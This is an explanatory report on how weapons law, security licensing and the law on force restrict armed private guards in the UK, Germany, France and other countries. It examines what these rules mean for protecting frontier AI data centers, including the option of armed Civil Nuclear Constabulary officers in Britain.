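# Restrictions on Armed Private Security Outside the United States

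## The three rules that decide whether a guard may carry a gun

Private guards protect people or property for a security company or a site owner and have no police status. They work in almost every country, at shops, banks, ports, power plants and data centers, and most carry no firearm. Some countries forbid private guards to have guns at work, others allow guns only for narrow tasks such as escorting cash, and in a few countries armed guards are common. Where private guards may not carry guns, a site that needs armed protection has to get it from the state's police, gendarmes, soldiers or special protection units.

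DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of police, armies and private security, describes the use of force as traditionally a prerogative of the state. These restrictions reflect that idea. DCAF also notes that legislation has increasingly let private providers sell security services, but a state can permit those services and still reserve guns for its own forces.

Three bodies of law determine whether a guard may carry a gun at a given site. Weapons law governs who may possess a firearm. Security licensing governs who may do guard work, of what kind and at which sites. The law on force governs when one person may shoot at another. For a foreign-owned site, all three are normally the law of the host state, the country where the site is located. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the use of mercenaries* (2017), a study of private security legislation in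 60 states, treats licensing, the acquisition of weapons and the use of force as separate subjects and describes wide differences in each. The study covers research from 2013 to 2016, so some of the laws it describes may have changed.

### One guard at one gate

Suppose a foreign company builds a data center and wants an armed guard at the vehicle entrance. It has found a former soldier who shoots well.

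A guard first needs a lawful gun. In the UN Human Rights Council study, Malaysia, Singapore, Sri Lanka and the South American states required special permits for security firearms. Côte d'Ivoire and Mali required the permit to name the activity for which the guard would use the weapon. Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore made permission depend on training, while Chile, Colombia and Ecuador capped the number of guns per company. Bolivia did not let private security providers use firearms.

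Weapons law also determines what kind of gun a guard may carry. *A Booming Business*, a 2011 study by the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, found that most security companies across 34 European states could use only handguns, and that almost all of those states prohibited automatic weapons. Turkey was an exception, allowing guards at oil refineries, oil wells and power plants to use sub-machine guns and G3 military rifles.

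Even with the permit, the guard and the employer need a security licence that covers the job. The UN Human Rights Council study found that China, the Philippines, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates required approval for both the company and each guard. Nationality can also be an obstacle. Mexico and Panama required the owners of security companies to be nationals, and Azerbaijan and Uzbekistan barred foreign security organizations. A data center owner cannot assume that the contractor it uses at home can work abroad.

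A licence may also allow guns only for certain tasks. According to the Small Arms Survey, private guards in China and France could carry firearms in 2011 only when escorting money to and from banks. Under such a rule, a guard may carry a pistol in an armored van but not at the gate of a data center. A government can also grant an exception to a single site, which neighboring sites cannot rely on. Sierra Rutile, a mine in Sierra Leone, obtained a decree that let it run the country's only armed private security force while a UN embargo barred arms sales to non-state groups.

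Our guard now has a lawful gun and a licence to carry it at the entrance. May the guard shoot a man who climbs the fence at night with bolt cutters and runs toward the building?

Under international human rights standards, a guard almost certainly may not shoot a man for cutting through a fence with bolt cutters. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Christof Heyns (2016), then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, set out two conditions that any use of force must meet. It must be necessary, meaning that no less harmful means would achieve the purpose, and proportionate, meaning that the benefit justifies the harm. He gives the example of a fleeing thief. Shooting may be necessary to stop the escape, but it is still disproportionate because the crime is comparatively minor. Lethal force, meaning force intended or likely to kill,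 is proportionate only when it protects a life, not property. Shooting the man at the fence could therefore be proportionate if he aimed a gun at somebody.

Heyns also argued that a private guard who is not working for the state has the same legal rights as any other citizen, but that courts should judge the guard more strictly because security companies are organized, claim expertise and prepare to use force. He added that guards, unlike police officers, can call the police. A guard who had the chance to call but didn't, and then used force, would have trouble showing that the company had taken proper precautions. Heyns argued that self-defence no longer justifies force by the guard once help from the authorities is "forthcoming". That looks too strong if an attacker is shooting while the police are still on their way, and a court might well read "forthcoming" narrowly.

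Not all national statutes follow this principle. Kyrgyzstan and Moldova allowed guards to use firearms against a group attack or an armed assault on protected property, and the UN Human Rights Council study, published a year after Heyns's report, listed both laws among its good examples. The conflict is limited, because an armed assault on a staffed building nearly always endangers somebody's life. It matters most for attacks on equipment with nobody nearby, such as an unstaffed substation. Lesotho and Mauritius had no special rule for guards and applied the same firearms rules as for the general population.

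The site in this example has paid for a permit, a licence and a trained guard, who may use the gun to save a life but not to protect the servers. A better weapon or a wider licence would not change that. A generous self-defence law also would not help a guard whose gun has to stay in the armory.

The UN Human Rights Council study divides national laws into two groups. Most of the Asian and Latin American states it reviewed let guards carry firearms under conditions. Other states, including Hungary, Morocco, Nigeria and Switzerland, prohibit this with listed exceptions. A site owner can learn more from the exceptions than from the general rule. In Switzerland, for example, one Geneva company had licences for a tenth of its staff to carry firearms in 2010.

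Practice can be stricter or looser than the written rules. Hakala (2012), in *Regulation of Manned Commercial Security Services*, interviewed officials and industry experts in Belgium, Estonia, New York, Queensland, South Africa and Sweden, and concluded that regulations may look quite similar on paper, but the reasons for them and the way authorities apply them are specific to each place. Kenya prohibited private guards from using firearms, but industry sources told a reporter in 2010 that some companies armed small elite units to protect important people and high-value sites.

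### Guarding and armed response

A site can be guarded without armed guards. The clearest vocabulary for distinguishing unarmed sites from unguarded ones comes from nuclear security, where governments have worked on the problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published its current recommendations on physical protection in 2011, and NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, still describes them as the internationally recognized benchmark.

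The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Glossary* (2020) defines a guard as a person responsible for patrolling, monitoring, assessing, escorting, controlling access or "providing initial response". The definition does not mention weapons. Elsewhere, the glossary lists guards and response forces as separate groups that a site's alarm station must communicate with. Response forces are armed, and their task is to stop an attack in progress.

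Physical protection combines detection, delay and response. Detection starts when a sensor or a person notices something, and is complete only when somebody has worked out what caused the alarm. Fences, vehicle barriers and hardened walls then slow the intruder down. The response has to reach the intruder before the intruder finishes, so a site with strong enough barriers can wait for armed help from outside. Unarmed guards can do nearly all the detection and contribute to the delay, but they cannot defeat attackers with rifles.

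An IAEA guide on physical protection allows the response to come from guards on the site, local police, or response forces stationed on or off the site. There are four possible suppliers when sorted by who holds the guns.

- Armed private guards, where weapons law, licensing and the law on force all permit them. They are already at the site and take orders from its owner or contractor.
- A site-paid public force, which means officers with public powers whose cost falls on the site they protect. They can be on the spot like private guards, but their authority comes from the state.
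- Ordinary police, who cover a whole district. They may have other calls to answer and, in some countries, may not carry guns themselves.
- The military, which has weapons that no police force has. Only the government can send it.

The categories sometimes overlap. The Small Arms Survey reported that Nigeria prohibited private guards from carrying firearms, but that officers of its Mobile Police were permanently seconded to most private security companies, usually with AK-47 or FN assault rifles. Clients of these companies therefore got armed protection from police officers.

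The choice of supplier also determines who controls the use of firearms. An owner can dismiss its own guards and, within the law, write their rules of engagement, but it has no such authority over a police commander or a general.

### How many guards there are, and how many guns

The best-known estimate of the world's private guards and their weapons is fifteen years old. The Small Arms Survey added up staff numbers for 70 countries from industry reviews, academic articles and press reports, and got a total of 19.5 million. It allowed for up to 6 million more in the rest of the world, giving a range of 19.5 to 25.5 million. Across the 70 countries, private security staff outnumbered police by 1.8 to 1. China, India and the United States, which together had 14 million of the staff, strongly influenced that ratio. In 39 of the 70 countries, there were more police officers than guards.

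To estimate the number of firearms, the Survey calculated guns per employee from reported company inventories, then applied ranges of ratios to countries that had staff figures but no inventories. The ranges ran from 0.01 to 0.05 guns per employee in China and India up to 3 to 4 in Afghanistan and Iraq, with most of Western Europe at 0.02 to 0.15 and Latin America at 0.3 to 0.8. For India's 7 million staff, this gives 70,000 to 350,000 guns. For the United States, the Survey judged that a quarter to a third of guards were armed on duty, allowed for guards who share a weapon between shifts, and used a ratio of 0.2 to 0.3. It used zero for countries that banned armed guards, including Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom.

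The total was 1.7 to 3.7 million legal firearms. More than half of the gap between the two figures comes from missing records in two entries, the countries with no staff data and the Latin American countries with no inventories. Even the upper figure was far below the 26 million firearms the Survey attributed to law enforcement and the 200 million it attributed to armed forces.

The share of private security staff authorized to carry a firearm varied widely between countries, including neighbors. It was about 2 percent in Sweden, 6 percent in Germany, 24 percent in Spain and 40 percent in Bulgaria.

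*Complexities in the Global Security Market*, published in 2024 by the industry associations ASIS International and SIA, estimates that there were 28.55 million full-time-equivalent frontline security staff in January 2023. The figure comes from a model built largely on market revenue, and it includes 21.7 million staff who work directly for the organizations they protect. Only 6.85 million work for outside contractors, far fewer than the 12 million security company staff that the 2011 study reported for China and India alone. The two studies evidently count different things, so the difference between their totals should not be read as growth. Hakala had complained that the field has no common definitions on which to build its statistics.

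There is no comparable update for security companies' guns. Small Arms Survey's *Estimating Civilian Owned Firearms* (2011) included these weapons in its civilian total. The Survey's later *Global Firearms Holdings* estimated that there were 857 million civilian, 133 million military and 23 million police firearms as of 2017, but gave no separate figure for private security.

### What a frontier AI site holds

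A frontier AI site is a data center that trains or runs the most capable AI models, or stores their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and clusters of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Military, industrial and infrastructure systems may also come to depend on the computing these sites provide. IAPS expects capable states, especially China and Russia, to try both theft and sabotage.

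Nuclear planners already separate those two threats. According to the IAEA guide, highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor is a target for thieves, while used fuel is too radioactive to steal easily but more attractive to a saboteur. Operators protect fresh and used fuel differently. A data center has a similar split, but the weights and the machinery sit in one complex.

A thief who wants weights has to reach them and get a copy out. IAPS regards weights as unusually defensible because the files run to terabytes and nobody can memorize them. But the copy can leave over a network, and a guard at the exit can't stop that. Guards matter when the thief needs to be physically close, to plug in a device, tamper with hardware or measure a chip's electrical emissions. The weights are the most valuable thing on the site, but a guard could rarely shoot to protect them. They are property,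 and a person who walks out with a copy threatens no one's life at that moment.

A saboteur can succeed without escaping. Wrecking transformers or cooling equipment may take minutes, and some of that equipment may stand outside the main building. Responders have to arrive before the damage is done, because catching the attackers afterwards does not restore the lost computing capacity. Sabotage with explosives or guns also endangers staff, which gives armed responders a firmer legal basis for lethal force than a quiet theft does.

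Gate guards and police patrols are of little use against missiles and drones, which struck data centers in the Gulf in 2026. Air defence is a job for the armed forces, which abroad means those of the host state or of an ally it has invited in.

IAPS expects energy shortages, slow permits and other constraints to push many AI data centers outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. It also argues that companies will tend to underinvest in protection against cyber breaches, because much of the harm would fall on others. The same reasoning applies to guards and walls. Companies are building or planning large AI data centers in countries including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, France and Norway. The Small Arms Survey's 2011 list of states that prohibited private guards from using firearms included Japan, Norway and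 the United Kingdom.

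## The United Kingdom: unarmed guards and armed constables

Private guards in Great Britain (England, Wales and Scotland) are unarmed because successive governments have held that protecting people or premises is not a good enough reason to have a firearm. The Firearms Act 1968 does not single out guards, and it leaves the police and the Home Office, the interior ministry, to judge whether an applicant's reason is good enough. A company that wants armed protection for a building therefore has to get it from the police. Since 2023, one specialist police force has been able to offer that protection to customers outside the nuclear industry.

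### Weapons and the "good reason" test

Section 5 of the Firearms Act lists prohibited weapons, which nobody may buy or possess without authority from the Home Secretary or, in Scotland, from Scottish ministers. The list includes nearly every gun a guard would want. According to the UK Government's *Guide on Firearms Licensing Law* (2026), the list covers machine guns, most self-loading rifles, and almost any firearm with a barrel under 30 centimetres or a total length under 60 centimetres, including ordinary handguns.

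The same section also covers weapons that discharge a noxious liquid or gas, such as pepper spray and CS spray, and a court held in 1988 that it covers stun guns. A site operator would need the same ministerial authority to equip guards with pepper spray as with pistols.

The Home Office normally grants section 5 authority only to applicants with a legitimate commercial need, after asking the local chief officer of police for any objections. Other guns, such as bolt-action rifles, require a firearm certificate from the police. The chief officer must be satisfied that the applicant has a "good reason" for having the gun and can have it without danger to public safety or the peace. Deer stalkers, target shooters, vets and genuine collectors can meet this test.

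In the chapter on good reason in its firearms guide, the Home Office tells police to refuse any application based on protecting the applicant, another person or premises. This applies to private security guards, bodyguards, banks and firms that protect valuables. The Home Office says that private possession and carriage of guns for protection would probably increase violence.

The test for shotguns is looser, because the applicant does not have to show a good reason for having one, and the police can refuse on this ground only if they show that he has none. This hardly helps a site owner, because a guard who wrote on the form that he wanted a shotgun to protect a data center would give the police that ground.

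The guide is advisory, and chief officers may depart from it if they can justify doing so. In theory, a chief officer could accept that an exceptional site had a good reason for armed guards. That seems unlikely for a data center, because the guide lists security guards among the applicants to refuse.

Northern Ireland has separate firearms legislation, a 2004 order that requires a certificate for firearms, including shotguns and most air guns. The Home Office's rule on protection expressly concerns Great Britain, so a company cannot assume it applies in Northern Ireland.

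### The exception at sea

The Home Office lets private guards carry prohibited weapons on UK-registered ships that face a risk of piracy. The permission covers passenger ships and larger cargo ships on international voyages through an area that includes parts of the Red Sea, the Gulf of Oman and the Indian Ocean. The shipping company must already follow the industry's recommended precautions in full, and both the company and the ship's master must have concluded that those precautions are not enough. An assessment must also show that armed guards would reduce the risk to people on board.

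The security company then applies for section 5 authority. It has to produce a provisional contract or letter of intent from a shipping company, justify the number and type of weapons, and submit every guard for criminal record checks. A first application can cover no more than 30 guards. The authority lasts one year initially and normally three years on renewal. Foreign security companies can apply, provided their guards will protect UK ships.

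The UK Government justifies the exception by the unique threat that piracy poses to ships in those waters. A ship in the Indian Ocean is also far from any police force, whereas a data center in England can call the police. There is no equivalent permission on land, and the policy does not extend to training these companies' guards with live firearms in the UK.

Still, the exception shows that section 5 can accommodate armed private guards. The power to authorize prohibited weapons is general, so ministers could probably extend it to guards at a building without a new Act of Parliament, but they have chosen not to.

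### What an unarmed guard may do

Guard work requires its own licence. The *Private Security Industry Act 2001* created the Security Industry Authority, which licenses guards, sets training standards and inspects security businesses. Working without a required licence is a crime punishable by up to six months in prison and a fine. Unlike the firearms legislation, this Act also covers Northern Ireland.

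The main licensing rules apply to people who work under a contract for the supply of services, which means guards from security companies. Guards whom a site employs directly need a licence only for activities that the Act places under additional controls. A data center owner might therefore need fewer licences for an in-house guard force than a contractor would, but employing guards directly would not make it any easier to arm them.

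Guards have the same power of arrest as any member of the public. In England and Wales, section 24A of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* allows a person who is not a constable (a police officer of any rank) to arrest anyone who is committing an indictable offence, meaning one that can go before a jury, or whom they reasonably suspect of committing one. There must also be a reason to act at once, such as preventing injury or damage or stopping the suspect from escaping, and it must not be reasonably practicable for a constable to make the arrest instead.

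The man with bolt cutters at the data center's fence commits criminal damage if he cuts it. That is an indictable offence, so a guard who sees him do it may arrest him if no police officer is there to make the arrest. If he had instead walked in through an open gate and was just standing on the grass, he would usually be only a trespasser. The guard could tell him to leave but could not arrest him for being there.

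Section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967 lets anyone in England and Wales use force that is reasonable in the circumstances to prevent a crime or make a lawful arrest. Northern Ireland has an equivalent provision in its own Act, and Scotland relies on common law.

Section 76 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 sets out how courts in England, Wales and Northern Ireland decide whether force was reasonable. They judge it on the facts as the person honestly believed them to be, and force that was disproportionate on those facts was not reasonable. Courts also make allowance for people who act honestly and instinctively, because someone in a struggle may not be able to measure force exactly.

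Householders have more latitude against intruders, and automatically lose a claim of self-defence only if their force was grossly disproportionate. That rule covers dwellings, so a guard at a data center cannot rely on it.

A guard may therefore grab a thief and hold him for the police, but almost certainly may not kill him to save a rack of servers. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets a stricter test for force that may kill, which must be absolutely necessary. The same law on force applies to constables, so an owner who obtains armed police gets people who may lawfully carry guns but have no wider right than guards to shoot in defence of property.

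### Armed constables for customers outside the nuclear industry

Most police officers in Great Britain do not carry guns either. One exception is the Civil Nuclear Constabulary (CNC), an armed police force that protects civil nuclear sites and escorts nuclear material in transit. Nuclear companies pay for most of its work.

The Energy Act 2023 allowed the Civil Nuclear Constabulary (CNC) to work for other customers. It inserted section 55A into the Energy Act 2004, under which the CNC may provide "additional police services" to any person if the Secretary of State consents. These services can protect places, people or materials. A place includes the buildings and equipment on a site, as well as vehicles, ships and aircraft. CNC officers have the full powers of a constable wherever they provide these services.

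The Civil Nuclear Police Authority, the public body responsible for the force, applies to the minister, so a site owner must first persuade the Authority. The minister must then consult the chief constable and may consent only if satisfied that the services are in the interests of national security, that they will not prejudice the CNC's nuclear work, and that it is reasonable in all the circumstances for the CNC to provide them.

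Consent lasts for a fixed period of up to five years. After consulting the Authority, the minister can withdraw it at any time if one of the tests is no longer met. The law requires only as much notice as is reasonably practicable. The chief constable also has a continuing duty to make sure that the extra work does not harm the nuclear mission.

Once consent is given, the Authority can sign an agreement with the customer. It must publish the customer's name as soon as reasonably practicable, along with as much about the location as it can without harming national security. The minister can order it to keep the location secret, but not the name.

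Local police could also bring CNC officers to a site. Under section 55B, the chief officer of another police force in England, Wales or Scotland can ask the CNC for officers if the force faces a special demand on its resources, and the force pays for them. A site owner cannot count on this, because the chief officer decides whether to ask.

Neither route covers Northern Ireland. Section 55A extends only to England, Wales and Scotland, and the Police Service of Northern Ireland is not among the forces that can ask for help under section 55B.

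### The four sites that already have it

The Civil Nuclear Constabulary soon used the new power, supporting a Home Office policing initiative at sea from May to November 2024, according to its *Additional services carried out by CNC under the Energy Act 2023* (2024). It has since worked on British-flagged cross-Channel ferries.

The Civil Nuclear Constabulary (CNC) set a closer precedent for a data center at the start of April 2025, when it took over protection of four non-nuclear sites. Its *Annual Business Plan 2026/27* shows them at Bacton in Norfolk, Easington on the Humberside coast, and St Fergus and Garlogie in Scotland. A gas and electricity resilience unit in the energy department oversees the service. Officers who already worked at the sites transferred into the force, so the CNC did not have to build these armed teams from nothing, whereas it would have to at a new data center.

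The force commits to less at these sites than at nuclear ones. At a nuclear site, its mission is to deter attackers, defend the material, deny them access to it and recover it if they seize it. At non-nuclear sites, its mission is to detect, deter and respond. Officers provide a visible armed presence and react to hostile activity "within existing resources", in support of the local police. The stated purpose is to prevent risk to life or serious disruption to essential services.

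Those limits would matter to an AI company. Sabotage of a data center fits the description of disruption to essential services fairly well, but theft of model weights fits it poorly, because the data center keeps running after somebody copies them. The non-nuclear mission also doesn't include recovering stolen material, and recovering a file that has already left the building may be impossible for any police force.

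The CNC is a public force under public command, but much of its money comes from customers. The plan lists EDF Energy, Sellafield Ltd, several other nuclear operators and National Grid Gas as major customers. The energy department pays up front for capital projects above £500,000, which are expected to cost about £11.2 million in 2026/27. The nuclear site companies repay this investment over time through depreciation charges. Section 55A sets no price for new customers and leaves the terms to the agreement. Armed cover around the clock takes a lot of staff, and pay makes up 69 percent of the force's planned spending.

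### Data centers as critical infrastructure

The UK government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Hewitt, 2026). The designation brings a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to security agencies and help in coordinating the emergency services after an incident, according to a government statement quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet. The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *Data centres as critical national infrastructure* that the designation also covers the cloud companies that use the buildings.

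None of this stations armed officers at a site. Coordinating the emergency services may bring police sooner or in greater numbers, but they still have to travel there after somebody raises the alarm. Section 55A does not mention the designation, so the designation neither satisfies nor replaces the national security test.

The Data Centre Covenant, which the finance ministry published on October 28, 2026, is a voluntary agreement on electricity and planning. Data centers that the government considers "strategic" can get help with grid connections if they meet five tests. *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the covenant's text, summarizes the test headed "Strengthen Britain's security". Under this test, the government asks operators to give public services secure and reliable access to computing, work with technical bodies such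 as the National Cyber Security Centre, share information with the government and join exercises on prioritizing essential services. The summary mentions no guards, police or weapons, and the help offered to operators does not include armed protection.

HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) may be more useful as evidence for an operator asking the minister for Civil Nuclear Constabulary (CNC) officers. In it, the government argues that AI is becoming integral to the health service, defence and other critical services, and that the country cannot rely entirely on data centers overseas.

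### An application by a foreign-owned AI data center

If the foreign company from the earlier example built its data center in England and asked the Civil Nuclear Police Authority for armed officers, its nationality would not formally bar the request, because section 55A allows services to "any person".

Under the first test, the minister has to find that protecting the model weights serves the national security of the United Kingdom, and the company's own losses are not enough to show this. The company could argue that a hostile state would gain a dangerous capability by stealing the weights. Its case would be stronger if the health service or the armed forces ran important work at the site, and weaker if all the computing served customers abroad.

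The next test is the workload of the Civil Nuclear Constabulary (CNC). The force has ended its work at the Hunterston nuclear site and is preparing to leave Harwell, and it sees non-nuclear work partly as a way to manage the effects of such closures on its workforce. It may therefore welcome a new customer. But new officers go through a two-year apprenticeship, and the CNC lists inadequate firearms training facilities in the south among its main risks. A site that opened before enough trained officers were available could fail this test even if everyone agreed it was important.

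The minister has the most discretion in judging reasonableness, since the Act gives no criteria for it. The minister might ask whether better barriers would give local armed police enough time to arrive. Precedent could also be a major concern. The UK has about 2 gigawatts of data center capacity and the government wants around 6 by 2030, so the owners of many other large sites could ask for the same treatment.

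If the minister agreed, the company would get armed officers with police powers at its site, under the chief constable's command. It could negotiate the level of service and the price, but it would have to accept that the nuclear sites come first in a crisis. The Authority would also publish the company's name, so an attacker would know that the company has something worth guarding.

The consent would expire after at most five years, while the data center would probably operate for much longer. A new minister could also decide that the tests were no longer met and withdraw the armed officers at fairly short notice, so the owner would be unwise to count on them and spend less on walls and vehicle barriers.

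No data center appeared on the CNC's list of protected sites in April 2026. If one has signed an agreement since then, the Authority has a legal duty to publish the customer's name.

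## European Union states: permits that differ by country and by site

The European Union has no common rule on armed guards, so arming guards can be legal in one member state and a crime in another. Germany and France both let private guards carry guns at a threatened site. A German applicant has to show that the site is in danger and that a gun would help, while France requires an exceptional risk to someone's life. In 2011, the Small Arms Survey listed Denmark and the Netherlands among the states that banned armed guards altogether.

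### Germany: one permit for one contract

Section 28 of Germany's Weapons Act allows a security company to have guns if it can show that it has, or will have, contracts that require guns to protect an endangered person or "object", such as a building or a shipment of cash.

After the current Act took effect in 2003, local authorities gave security companies general carry permits. Guards could take guns only on jobs that needed them, but the company decided which jobs those were. New administrative rules ended this practice in early 2012. A Bavarian contractor went to court when his district office refused to extend his two general permits.

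Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the plaintiff in November 2015, holding that a carry permit can cover only a specific contract for a specific person or object. The judgment appears in Landesanwaltschaft Bayern's *Waffenrecht* (2016), a notice from the office that represents Bavaria in the administrative courts. The court reasoned that the danger to a site depends on the circumstances of that site, so nobody can assess it for a whole company at once. The authority must make this assessment before it issues the permit and cannot leave it to the company. In practice, the police supply a threat analysis. The court also cited the purpose of the Weapons Act, which is to limit the number of privately held guns and the occasions for carrying them to what is strictly necessary.

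The contractor offered little evidence for his site-protection work beyond keywords such as "alarm response" and "commercial property". He had a better argument for his work at trade fairs, where his guards collected between €50,000 and €184,000 a day from the tills and took some of it to the bank. The court accepted that this money was at increased risk of robbery, but still refused the permit because he had not described how a transport normally ran, how robbers might attack it and what an armed guard could do about it.

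A data center operator's contractor would face the same questions. Saying that the building holds valuable AI models would probably not be enough, since the court refused to assume that even cash transports need guns. The contractor would have to describe a plausible attack that an armed guard could stop. An armed raid on the electrical transformers might qualify, but theft of model weights over a network would not.

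Companies that only carry out armed cash transports still get general permits under the administrative rules, according to Landesanwaltschaft Bayern. A company that also guards buildings cannot use this exception. The exception fits poorly with the court's reasoning about cash.

The contractor in that case already had guns. A newer company tried to get its first, arguing that it could not win or even advertise for armed contracts without one. It wanted only a possession card, which lets the holder buy and keep a gun but not carry it in public. The Munich administrative court rejected the claim in *Anforderungen für die Erteilung einer Waffenbesitzkarte für Bewachungsunternehmen* (VG München, 2023), holding that buying and owning a gun also require a specific guarding contract.

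The court accepted that planned contracts can be enough for a new company, because otherwise the companies already in the market would form what it called a "closed shop". But the negotiations must have gone far enough to make armed work reasonably likely. A business idea or a few vague conversations with possible clients are not enough. For a new data center, this means that the owner and the security company should settle most of their contract before the company applies for guns.

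### Getting and keeping a German permit

In Germany, local authorities decide on permits. In Berlin, this is the job of the police weapons office. The Berlin police's *Waffenrecht* (2026) lists the office's requirements as of May 2026. Applicants must submit contracts or offers that show the type and extent of the work and name the people, sites or valuables to be protected. An employed guard also needs a statement from the employer that the job requires a gun. The office gives the permit to the employer's responsible person, so a guard who changes jobs does not take it along.

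A permit lasts up to three years, and the Berlin police can extend it twice for up to three years each time. The Federal Administrative Court held that an extension must meet the same conditions as a first permit, so a company must show that the danger persists. Guards may carry guns only while performing the contract, and carrying one on another job is a crime.

Armed guards in Germany need a weapons course of 24 full hours, which is longer than the basic course and has extra teaching on self-defence law and on shooting, especially with handguns. VG München noted that the requirement applies to employees as well as to the company's permit holder. The course is little preparation for a fight with attackers who have rifles, but German law seems to assume that armed guards will face robbers, and the cash-transport cases support this reading.

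The minimum age can depend on which office handles the application. Berlin requires applicants to be at least 25, while the federal government's description of the permit in the FIM-Portal, a catalogue of public services, gives a minimum of 18.

Guards do not need a carry permit on enclosed private property if the person in control of the property consents. Armed guards at a data center could therefore patrol inside the fence without carry permits, but would need them to check the public road outside. The Berlin police must still confirm that they do not object to the company handing out its guns for this work. The company must also prove danger to justify owning the guns, and the Munich court requires a specific contract for that.

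Section 28 of the Weapons Act is written for companies that guard other people's lives and property as a business. An owner that employed its own guards would probably have to justify their guns under another part of the Act, which might be harder.

Parliament amended the Weapons Act extensively in October 2024, after both judgments. The Bayerischer Landkreistag (2025), the association of Bavaria's rural districts, circulated a follow-up bill to correct errors in those amendments and require permits for certain powerful air guns. The contract requirement evidently survived the 2024 amendments, since the Berlin police still ask for contracts in 2026.

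### France: an exceptional risk to life

France created a separate category for armed guards at fixed sites in 2017. Article L.611-1 of the *Code de la sécurité intérieure* (internal security code) lists the kinds of private security work that the state regulates. The first entry covers ordinary guarding, and the next, 1° bis, covers the same work done by armed guards where the circumstances expose the guards or the people in the guarded place to "un risque exceptionnel d'atteinte à leur vie" (an exceptional risk to their lives). The article has separate entries for cash transport, bodyguards and the protection of French-flagged ships against piracy and terrorism.

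The French test is narrower than the German one because it requires exceptional danger to people. An unoccupied warehouse full of gold would be an endangered object under the German Act, but it would fall under 1° bis only if the guards themselves were in exceptional danger. Similarly, the owner of a data center with expensive chips and a few technicians on site at night would have to present evidence of danger to people, such as a credible threat of an armed attack. The article does not define "exceptional".

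An amendment debated in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of France's parliament, described armed surveillance as an exception, allowed only under conditions strictly set by law. It also proposed limiting other guards, from January 2018, to category D weapons, the lowest class in French weapons law.

Each guard needs a professional card from CNAPS, France's private security regulator. CNAPS was still expecting to issue the first cards for guards with category B (which includes handguns) or category D weapons in 2020, three years after the law.

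The company needs its own authorization, separate from the guard's, to acquire and hold weapons. According to *Acquisition de munitions d'entraînement par les entreprises de sécurité privée*, a guide from the French gun owners' association UFA, the prefecture (which represents the national government in each department) then decides how much training ammunition the company may have.

Training rules in the Journal officiel (2024), the government gazette, cover initial weapons handling and regular shooting practice. A training provider may take at most four trainees per instructor and firing point, and twelve per session, so a force of sixty guards would need at least five sessions for each round of practice.

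French guards also have to stay on the property they protect. According to an older ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, that property includes the site's private car parks and open land, but no part of the public road, even right next to the fence. The prefect can make an exception and allow patrols on the road against theft, damage or break-ins if the property faces a proven risk of attack.

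The first article of the 2017 law that reformed French police use of weapons covers when police and gendarmes may fire (Journal officiel, 2017). It does not mention private guards, so a guard in a 1° bis post should not expect the same authority to shoot as a gendarme.

### What the European comparisons measure

Germany and France are fairly typical of Europe in allowing weapons under permit, if a 2013 industry survey is right. The Confederation of European Security Services (CoESS), the industry's employers' association, collected answers on the 27 EU states of the time and seven other European countries. *CoESS' Facts & Figures 2013*, by Cools and Pashley, reported that about 82 percent of the 34 countries allowed private guards to use weapons, and the same share required a special licence. In about 59 percent, guards had only the rights of an ordinary citizen.

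Fourteen countries, including Austria, Denmark, Italy and the United Kingdom, supplied no new statistics, so the survey uses its earlier reports for them. It reports that 88.46 percent of countries have rules on storing weapons after hours. That percentage matches 23 out of 26 countries, which suggests that some questions did not apply to every country or went unanswered. Cools and Pashley warned readers to take the response rate into account.

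Their summary also refers to "weapons", not specifically firearms, so the 82 percent may include countries that allow only batons or pepper spray. The figure therefore doesn't show what share of European countries allow guards to carry guns.

The survey lists Denmark among the countries where private guards could use weapons on ships, despite Denmark's recorded ban on armed guards. Denmark therefore seems to have distinguished between land and sea, as the United Kingdom did.

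Cools and Pashley also rated countries by how strict their private security laws were. Spain, Sweden and Belgium were "very strict", France, Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom were "medium", and Austria, Poland and the Czech Republic were "low". These ratings have little to do with whether guards can carry guns. Spain authorized many of its guards to carry firearms, while the United Kingdom authorized none on land.

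*Comparing private security regulation in the European Union*, by Button and Stiernstedt, two criminologists at the University of Portsmouth, contains the most detailed ranking. They scored 26 of the then 28 member states on 22 criteria worth 100 points, leaving out Croatia and Hungary for lack of data. Legislation accounted for 56 points, and what they called its "societal foundation", which includes training and enforcement, for 44. They took the criteria mainly from a UN handbook, CoESS reports and earlier academic work, and adjusted the questions and weights as they went through the data. They answered the questions using published studies, official documents and personal contacts.

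Belgium came first with 94 points. Spain came second, with 88 points in one table and 92 in another. Germany had 66, France 64, the Netherlands 62, Poland 60, Denmark 58 and the United Kingdom 54. The Czech Republic came last with 22. The average was 64.

For a site owner, the biggest problem with the ranking is that rules on weapons and special equipment count for only 2 points, while training counts for 32. Denmark got both points for weapons and the Netherlands got neither, although both countries were on the Small Arms Survey's list of bans, so the score evidently does not show whether a guard may have a gun. Button and Stiernstedt also deliberately left out compliance, so a country can score well even if nobody follows its rules.

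Button and Stiernstedt used 120 hours of training as their minimum standard for an unarmed guard, and found only seven countries that required at least that much. Sweden required 288 hours, Spain 180 and Belgium 127, while the Netherlands and Greece required a diploma instead. Austria, Ireland and the United Kingdom were among the countries that required no training or little more than a few days. Poland appears both among the seven, with 245 hours, and among the countries that required hardly any training, so its figure is unreliable.

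These numbers are also old. A company can use them to decide which questions to ask a national regulator, but not to determine whether its guards may carry guns today.

### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

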